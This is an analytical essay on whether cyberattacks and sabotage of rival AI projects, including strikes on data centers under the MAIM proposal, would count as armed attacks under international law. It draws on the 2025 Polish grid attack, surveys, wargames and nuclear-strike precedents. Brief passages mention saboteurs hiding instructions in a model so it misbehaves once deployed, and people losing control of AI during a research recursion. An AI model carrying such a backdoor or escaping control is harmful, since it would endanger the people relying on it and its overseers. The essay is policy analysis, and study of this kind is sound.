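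Polish officials disagreed about how serious the danger had been. Gawkowski said that the country had been "very close to a blackout" (The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026)). Two days later, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the attacks could not have caused a total blackout, though 500,000 people would have lost electricity if they had succeeded (Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026)). CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk's claim about a total blackout, since it found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

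Even a successful attack might have fallen short of most thresholds. At the death rates estimated for the Spanish, New York and Texas blackouts, a power cut affecting 500,000 people would kill roughly 2 to 12 people. That might meet Estonia's stated threshold but probably not Switzerland's. Losing heat in a snowstorm could have killed more, especially if repairs had taken days.

Tusk blamed groups linked to Russia's secret services and promised stricter security rules for energy companies (Polish government, *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure*, 2026). In July 2026 Britain and the EU attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organizations in a wider package against Russian hackers and propagandists (UK government, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*). The EU sanctioned nine people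 and four organizations and called the operations in Poland "sabotage" (EEAS, *Cyber / Russia*). Neither announcement describes anyone on its list as an officer of Centre 16.

In its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), Poland backed the sanctions as a reaction to "malicious actions violating international law". That phrase could cover anything from a breach of sovereignty to an armed attack. None of the three governments used the term "armed attack" or claimed a right of self-defense in its statement.

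### What people chose in surveys and wargames

Researchers can ask people about attacks that have never happened, including ones that kill thousands. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labor market and had each read about an attack on American infrastructure. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine scenarios in which an enemy attacks a power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means, causing economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

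Support for airstrikes varied with the means of attack even when the harm was the same. Kreps and Schneider wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that when an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. If the respondents were spread evenly over the nine scenarios, only about 120 people read each one, so each percentage could be off by about 9 points either way.

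Kreps and Schneider suggest that people struggle to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, or find it less frightening because there are no bombs. Governments, by contrast, say that the means of attack should not matter. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, and a president who wanted to strike would have it before making any case to the public.

Deaths also mattered most in other surveys. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that American casualties sharply raised support for retaliatory airstrikes. Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation as the harm grew, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Respondents also thought billions of dollars in losses deserved about the same response as several deaths. That view is closer to France's position on economic damage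 than to most governments'.

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran a larger survey, described in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). They asked 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel to advise an invented country, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons and claimed the same territory. Jensen and Valeriano varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green could respond with cyber operations.

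| Recommended strategy | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 39% | 51% | 47% |
| Respond proportionally | 51% | 33% | 47% |
| Escalate | 10% | 16% | 6% |

Cyber triggers and cyber options made little difference to how many people chose to escalate. Among Americans, for example, the share ranged only from 8% to 11% across the four versions. Cyber options did change which milder steps people chose. Without cyber options, 110 Americans recommended a show of military force, compared with 66 in a group of nearly the same size that had them.

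Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. Their survey supports only part of this. Each person made one set of choices at the start of the crisis and never saw how Purple reacted, so the survey can't show whether Purple would have found a cyber operation less provocative than a show of force. A few people also chose very dangerous options. Among Russians who escalated by cyber means, the most common choice was an attack on the rival's nuclear command system, though only 24 people picked it and the preference could be due to chance.

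Wargames put players closer to the position of real leaders. Schneider compared games that American officials played between 2011 and 2016, and found that the officials were reluctant to escalate. They used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. Kreps and Schneider add that players were more likely to ignore cyberattacks of any size than to answer them with military force.

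The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which players representing China's leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. In a related survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an offensive option.

### Why governments have held back

The simplest explanation is that the attacks did too little harm. None of those in the table clearly killed anyone, and most of the damage was reversible. But governments sometimes use force over small losses. In December 2019 a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed one American contractor, and two days later the United States bombed the militia it blamed. That militia was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons.

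Russia's power probably explains some of the restraint, because governments have also held back after physical attacks they blamed on Russia. In 2018 Britain called the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury an unlawful use of force by Russia and expelled 23 diplomats. Poland closed a Russian consulate after saboteurs blew up a section of railroad in November 2025. All the suspected attackers in the table are nuclear-armed states except Iran, and Albania had no realistic way to bomb Iran by itself.

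Doubt about who attacked does less to explain why governments held back from force than people often assume. Governments eventually blamed Russia for NotPetya and Iran for the attack on Albania, but still did not use force. In the Polish case, the security company ESET blamed Sandworm, part of Russia's military intelligence service, while CERT Polska found links to a different group and the EU and Britain blamed the FSB. They disagreed about which part of the Russian state was responsible, but all pointed to Russia. Doubt may still have mattered in the first days, when force would have been easiest to defend as necessary.

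Governments can also respond with sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges, which let ministers act visibly without risking soldiers' lives. Cyber operations can replace force after a physical attack. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States attacked Iranian computers instead of launching airstrikes.

AI would weaken the first of these explanations most, because the effects of attacks will stay small only as long as the attacks keep failing or stopping early. In Poland, the hackers' tools worked through each network one device at a time and stopped when an attempt on one device failed. Some computers survived because their owners had changed the factory-set password. An AI agent might have looked for another way in and continued to the next device. It would still have had to get past the large plant's security software, and defenders can use AI to find weak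 passwords first.

AI's effect on the other explanations is less clear. Faster attribution would remove some early doubt about who carried out an attack, while shared tools and forged clues would add to it. AI should also make it easier to respond with cyber operations, which gives governments another alternative to missiles. It does not reduce the danger of fighting a nuclear-armed state, and leaders may become more cautious if they expect their own power grid to be attacked next.

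A government may also lose confidence in milder responses after trying them. Between NotPetya and the attack on Poland, governments spent seven years imposing sanctions and bringing criminal charges. If AI let Russia repeat the attack on Poland every month, governments would find it harder to present another round of sanctions as an adequate response.

### How far the record can be trusted

Broader studies also find that states show restraint. Valeriano and Jensen examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, and found few attacks that sought a decisive effect. They also found that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations show little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

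The real attacks discussed here all did limited harm. In the table's six cases other than the Ukrainian blackouts, no victim is known to have responded with force. But even if governments answered 39% of such attacks with force, six in a row without a forceful response would happen about one time in twenty. There are no cases of attacks that killed dozens of people. One of the few deaths that a hospital has publicly linked to a cyberattack followed a criminal gang's attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024, and the hospital described the delayed test result as only one of several causes.

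Attackers may also have limited the harm they did because they feared a military response. If so, the lack of military strikes in response partly reflects successful deterrence, and it doesn't show that a graver attack would also go unanswered. The Polish case fits this explanation poorly, since the hackers were trying to destroy equipment in midwinter, and luck and good defenses helped stop them. But they may have judged that a local outage would not lead to war.

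Most of the known cases also come from relatively calm periods, so they provide little evidence about how governments would respond to a cyberattack during a standoff over Taiwan. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods, because they give leaders a less threatening option than conventional weapons, but can push states toward war in an acute crisis.

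Some responses remain completely secret. A victim may have disabled an attacker's computers without telling anyone, which outsiders would see as restraint. An unexplained explosion could in principle also be a response to a cyberattack.

Physical attacks that kill many people may be a better guide to how states would respond to cyberattacks above the threshold. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and fired missiles at targets there about two weeks later. It did so despite disputed evidence, the option of diplomacy and the obvious risk of escalation between two nuclear-armed countries. Kreps and Schneider's results suggest that the public would have been somewhat less eager for airstrikes if hackers had killed the same 26 people by crashing a train, but they don't suggest that India's government would have ruled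 airstrikes out.

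## Sabotage of rival AI projects and strikes on data centers

Some American strategists have discussed attacking a rival's AI projects before those projects have hurt anyone, whereas India fired its missiles after gunmen had killed 26 people. The options they discuss range from spying and hacking to missile strikes on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. If a state sabotaged a rival in these ways, the rival would have to decide whether the sabotage was an armed attack, and the saboteur would probably claim self-defense.

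### The case for mutual sabotage

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and think no great power would let a rival be the only one to have it.

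The fear rests mainly on AI that does AI research. If thousands of AI systems could design their own successors without people, a lead of a few months might grow into an enormous gap. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion". The leading state could then invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise not to use this power, but no one could make it keep that promise. People could also lose control of the AI during a recursion, which would endanger the leading state's allies as well as its enemies.

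Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to interfere, starting with the mildest methods. Spies would find out what a project was doing, and hackers or bribed insiders would then secretly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data center's cooling or a nearby power plant and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because if every state expected its rivals to wreck a bid for dominance, none would have much reason to make one.

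They also proposed ways to keep this standoff stable. States would tell each other which AI projects they could not tolerate and how they would escalate against them. They would avoid protecting data centers so heavily that a rival saw it as a bid for dominance. In time they would verify each other's conduct, for example by checking where AI chips are located and using AI systems to help inspect data centers.

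Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work might build its data centers far from cities, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. It might also deliberately stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, because a rival that can watch a project and hack it has less reason to bomb it.

### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney, a researcher at the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. China is the saboteur in this version because the United States leads in AI, but the roles could be reversed.

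| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. That chance would fall to 15% if each estimate were 10 points lower and rise to 39% if each were 10 points higher.

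The same figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. This outcome would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might only rebuild and carry on. But it is the outcome in which a military response is most likely, and it is not much less likely than the one MAIM's supporters hope for.

China would first have to notice that a dangerous project was under way. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could follow the technical work, because American labs are unlikely to be secure enough to stop them. But predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than stealing documents about it. Influential people in China also seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models can become superintelligent, so accurate reports might not alarm them.

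Even an alarmed government would need to know when to act. A missile launch is a single event, but the United States could add computing power and automate research gradually, never giving China an obvious moment to intervene. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. Russia can't know exactly which drone flight would lead a NATO country to shoot, and it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. NATO makes a similar argument for its vague threshold for cyberattacks. In both cases, a state could cross the line by accident.

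A six-month delay could be enough, because the American lead has been about that long. But if the United States then resumed work, China would have to attack again. China would also need to restrain its own projects. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

The United States could make the attacks less effective by moving its computers underground or spreading a training run over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt this could happen soon, because the best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they can't easily go underground. They say protecting everything else a saboteur might attack, including the supply of chips, would also take time and slow AI development. That seems right for the near future. The delay also gives a worried rival a reason to attack before the protection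 is finished.

### Objections to MAIM and the reply

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue the comparison fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, can be seen in time to respond and is easy to trace, and the victim's surviving weapons would almost certainly reach their targets, whereas an AI project may be hidden, its danger is hard to judge, and sabotage might do no lasting harm. Governments also don't yet share an understanding that building a large data center could provoke an attack.

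They also doubt that China would carry out its threat. They take the 2018 US nuclear posture review to mean that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. A missile strike on American soil would be very dangerous under any doctrine, so the argument doesn't depend on that review.

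Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation doesn't fit because MAIM works by disrupting a project in advance rather than by punishing an attack. They say sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line and expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

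They are right that a saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike to spoil a training run. Their point about attribution fits less well with their plan to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that worse will follow, because a warning from an unknown sender is hard to heed. If the victim guesses wrong about who sent it, it may threaten a country that had nothing to do with the sabotage.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, raise a problem that Hendrycks and Khoja also answer. A state may have little reason to give in to the threat of sabotage, because giving in would mean losing its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose if its rivals sabotaged it. Suppose a government values its project at 100 points and expects sabotage to succeed 70% of the time. Continuing is worth 30 points on average, so if protecting the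 data centers costs 20, the government is still 10 points better off than if it stops. But if each successful attack also did 50 points of damage to something else, such as the power grid, continuing would leave the government 25 points worse off than stopping.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose safer research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. This is a fair reply if the aim is to slow an AI race. But sabotage still deters best when it damages more than the AI project, which is also when the victim could most easily call it an armed attack.

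Other analysts reject the premise that a rival's lead would be intolerable. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* presents a case for restraint in which China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat", partly because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, seek stability through resilient AI systems instead of vulnerable ones. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to bomb the rival's data centers.

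### An American proposal to plan for strikes

The idea of attacking AI projects attracted much wider attention in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the think tank CNAS, studied how the United States and China might behave if one of them neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than predicting when it will arrive.

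Stokes wants the US government to run an exercise that explores what might lead it to block a Chinese AGI project and what means it would use. This recommendation is narrower than the headline of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), a story from the South China Morning Post, suggests. Stokes also recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI projects, tracking the computing power and other inputs that AGI would need, opening diplomatic channels, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

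Stokes discusses bombing as an option, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that Stokes considers bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in September, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

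Stokes is less worried about sabotage by hackers, writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Governments' restraint after past cyberattacks partly supports this, but none of those attacks hit a project that the victim thought would decide its place in the world.

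Stealing the technology would carry much less legal risk than sabotage, and it could close the gap between the two countries without slowing either one. But Stokes warns that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't been organized to gather technological secrets.

Parts of the CNAS study weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. AGI might also arrive gradually and without outsiders noticing. A president could then be asked to order a strike without knowing whether China had already built AGI, or whether it would matter as much as advisers feared.

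Critics responded mainly to the idea of bombing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that it could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called attacking data centers because of how China might use them later "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha reported the criticism that the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state newspaper Global Times, said that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but under nearly every threshold that states have declared, China could call the bombing of a major data center an armed attack.

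### Whether sabotage would be an armed attack

Suppose State A's hackers break into State B's largest AI data center. In the mildest version, they alter the training data, and after three months State B has a useless model. The wasted computing cost $500 million, but nobody is hurt and every machine still works.

Almost none of the declared criteria would cover this sabotage. France lists considerable economic damage among the effects that could amount to an armed attack, but the $500 million loss is less than 0.02% of France's yearly output. State B's more serious loss is three months of its lead over State A, and governments don't list lost technological advantage among such effects. If the model was for State B's military, France might call the sabotage a use of force, though not necessarily an armed attack.

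The harm could also come later. Delaney points out that a saboteur might hide instructions in a model that make it misbehave after its owner puts it to use. If State B installed the model in hospitals and it killed patients by giving them the wrong doses, the deaths would count as effects of the sabotage. State A could hardly call them unforeseeable if it knew that hospitals would use the model. A saboteur could also falsely claim to have tampered with a model. The owner might then not trust it for military work, even though nothing had been damaged.

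In a second version, the hackers switch off the cooling and disable the alarms and automatic shutdown, and 50,000 chips burn out. At $30,000 each, they cost $1.5 billion. This resembles Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran and was, the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed, a use of force. The damage would cost far more than Stuxnet's, and it would meet Poland's threshold of damage to "property of significant value" and probably Switzerland's threshold of extensive material damage. Many governments could call it an armed attack, although some might hesitate because State A had broken only computers that State B could replace.

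If the overheated equipment started a fire that killed twelve technicians, the argument for calling the sabotage an armed attack would be much stronger, because it would have directly caused deaths as well as destruction. Delaney lists killing AI researchers one at a time among the harsher measures China might take. Many governments would also consider that a use of force, as Britain did the Salisbury poisoning.

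The table gives the most likely legal position for each step, assuming that State B knows who was responsible and that State A has no legal excuse.

| What State A does | Probably an armed attack? | What State B could lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Spies on the project | No | Protest, expel diplomats, impose sanctions; countermeasures if it treats the intrusion as a breach of sovereignty |
| Corrupts a training run | No | Countermeasures without force, if it considers the sabotage illegal |
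| Burns out thousands of chips | Possibly | Force if it was an armed attack and more sabotage is likely; otherwise countermeasures |
| Causes a fire that kills a dozen staff | Probably | Force, if necessary and proportionate |
| Bombs the data center | Almost certainly | Force, if necessary and proportionate |

An attack on the power supply could do more harm than an attack on the data center itself. Wrecking a nearby power station to stop a training run might black out the surrounding towns, and the government would judge the attack as it would any other that caused a blackout. A data center can also serve other customers. If the one in State B stored hospital records, cutting it off could delay treatment hundreds of miles away. Building AI data centers in remote places, with their own power and no other customers, would reduce both dangers.

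MAIM's ladder of escalation could make it easier for the victim to justify force. If State A had announced that it would start with small acts of sabotage and move to larger ones until State B gave up, State B could argue that the incidents came from the same state, served the same purpose and should count as one attack. The announcement would also be evidence that more attacks were coming, which State B would need to show to justify using force after an attack had ended. The corrupted training runs would still count for little, because governments add up physical harm and serious disruption, not failed experiments.

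### Whether stopping a rival's AI could be self-defense

Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage in response can be a form of self-defense. A state that expects to be helpless once a rival's project succeeds has no strategic reason to wait. But international law doesn't treat the growth of a rival's power as an armed attack, however frightening it is.

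The International Court of Justice addressed a similar complaint in the Nicaragua case, where the United States had objected to Nicaragua's military buildup. The Court replied that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, except for limits the state has accepted, for instance by treaty. A data center running AI researchers' experiments is further from an attack than the tanks and aircraft that concerned the United States. It also may not be a state project. Private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, so China would first have to explain why it was defending itself against the United States rather than against a business.

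State A would therefore have to argue that an attack was imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The legal meaning of "imminent" is narrower, because the armed attack itself must be imminent, not just the ability to carry one out. So the positions of France, Germany and Brazil would all exclude a strike on a project that might only become dangerous later.

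Australia's "last opportunity" standard comes closest to permitting a strike. State A could argue, perhaps correctly, that its last opportunity to defend itself is before State B's training run ends, because no defense would work afterward. But State A would still have to show that State B had decided to attack, and State B may want the AI to cure diseases, make money or deter State A. If the possibility of a later attack were enough to justify a strike, each side in an AI race could lawfully bomb the other.

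A strike on a data center could be lawful under the *Caroline* test, and probably under France's, if State A had better evidence, such as an intercepted order to use the finished model that night to disable its nuclear forces, and knew the attack would run from that building. State A would then be stopping an attack rather than a research program. It would also have to show that it could not stop the attack by cutting the data center's network connections or disabling it by hacking.

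A state could justify milder sabotage as a countermeasure only if the target state had broken the law first, and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. If China and the United States agreed to ban fully automated AI research, a breach by one could allow the other to disrupt the offending project by cyber means. The response could not involve force, so a missile strike would not qualify. A treaty of the kind MAIM's supporters want could therefore make the lower steps of their escalation ladder lawful.

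The general rules on state responsibility also excuse some illegal acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A government might invoke this rule if it had strong evidence that a rival was about to lose control of a dangerous AI. The rule can't excuse aggression, so at most it could cover sabotage below the level of force. The Security Council could authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against itself.

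### What attacks on nuclear programs suggest

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is useful because governments have bombed several nuclear sites to keep a weapon from being built, and other states have had to decide whether those strikes were legal.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defense, arguing that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, with the United States voting in favor. Israel's case was in some ways stronger than a case for bombing a data center would be, because Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and a nuclear bomb has fewer peaceful uses than an advanced AI model.

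The reaction to later strikes was less clear. Few governments protested when Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, but Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, so it offered no legal argument for others to accept. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, nine days after Israel began its own campaign. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defense, and Iran and others called the strikes illegal. Because a war was already under way, these strikes are a poor precedent for a strike in peacetime. Silence or division after the raids on Syria and Iran doesn't show that states agree they may bomb dangerous technology in advance.

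Iran and Iraq had also promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so other governments could accuse them of breaking that promise, even if the breach would not by itself have justified force. Countries have made no comparable promise not to train powerful AI models.

The raids are only limited evidence that bombing ends a nuclear program. After Osirak, Iraq expanded a secret effort to make bomb material by another method. American strikes on Iran resumed in February 2026, eight months after the first ones. An AI program could be harder to stop in one respect, because the owner can copy a finished model's files to another site. Bombing a data center during a training run might set the owner back by months, but if the run had finished, the model could already be stored elsewhere.

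The targets' ability to hit back matters even more. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 had nuclear weapons, and Israel could expect to survive any retaliation. China could answer an American strike with nuclear missiles. Even if it kept its promise never to use them first, it could still attack American data centers, bases or ships with conventional weapons.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

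Data centers have already come under military attack. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. Amazon said that drones hit two of its sites in the Emirates directly and that another came down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Its cloud services in the region suffered outages.

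These strikes are good evidence that a few drones can disable an expensive data center, but they are little evidence of whether a cyberattack would lead to a missile strike. The war had already begun, and Iran was neither responding to sabotage of its computers nor trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, which describes Iran's attack better than MAIM does.

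The location of a data center also matters legally. The data centers belonged to an American company but stood in the Emirates and Bahrain, so those two countries were the most obvious victims. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States could at least point to ships that flew its flag, but a data center has no comparable legal nationality. If China bombed an American company's AI project in the Gulf in peacetime, the host country could claim self-defense and ask the United States for help. The United States itself would have a weaker claim than if the same computers had been in Texas. Companies that build their largest AI projects abroad may therefore make them less risky for a rival to attack.

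### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI, though they are not known to have discussed limits on sabotage. According to CNAS, prospects for diplomacy improved after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Before the two met again in September, Stokes thought the best realistic result was for both sides to call the talks constructive. The two leaders went somewhat further and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to the American account, they also agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation.

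The November understanding would apply to a missile strike on a data center but would not forbid one. It probably wouldn't apply to an AI agent that quietly corrupted a training run. Neither government has publicly promised to leave the other's AI projects alone, and each has reasons to keep the option of interfering with them. The United States might want it in case China makes a surprise breakthrough, and China might want it because it is behind in AI.

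A formal treaty would be difficult. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which inspectors can count, because the same data center can train a medical model one month and a hacking model the next. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the two countries trust each other enough to slow down together without a way to check compliance.

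The incident channel could still help with the simpler problem of accidents mistaken for sabotage. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips and coding mistakes, and a government that feared sabotage might blame its rival. Officials could use the channel to ask the rival before they retaliated. A denial wouldn't settle the question, because a guilty government would also deny involvement, so the government that suspected sabotage would need to give its own engineers enough time to find the cause.
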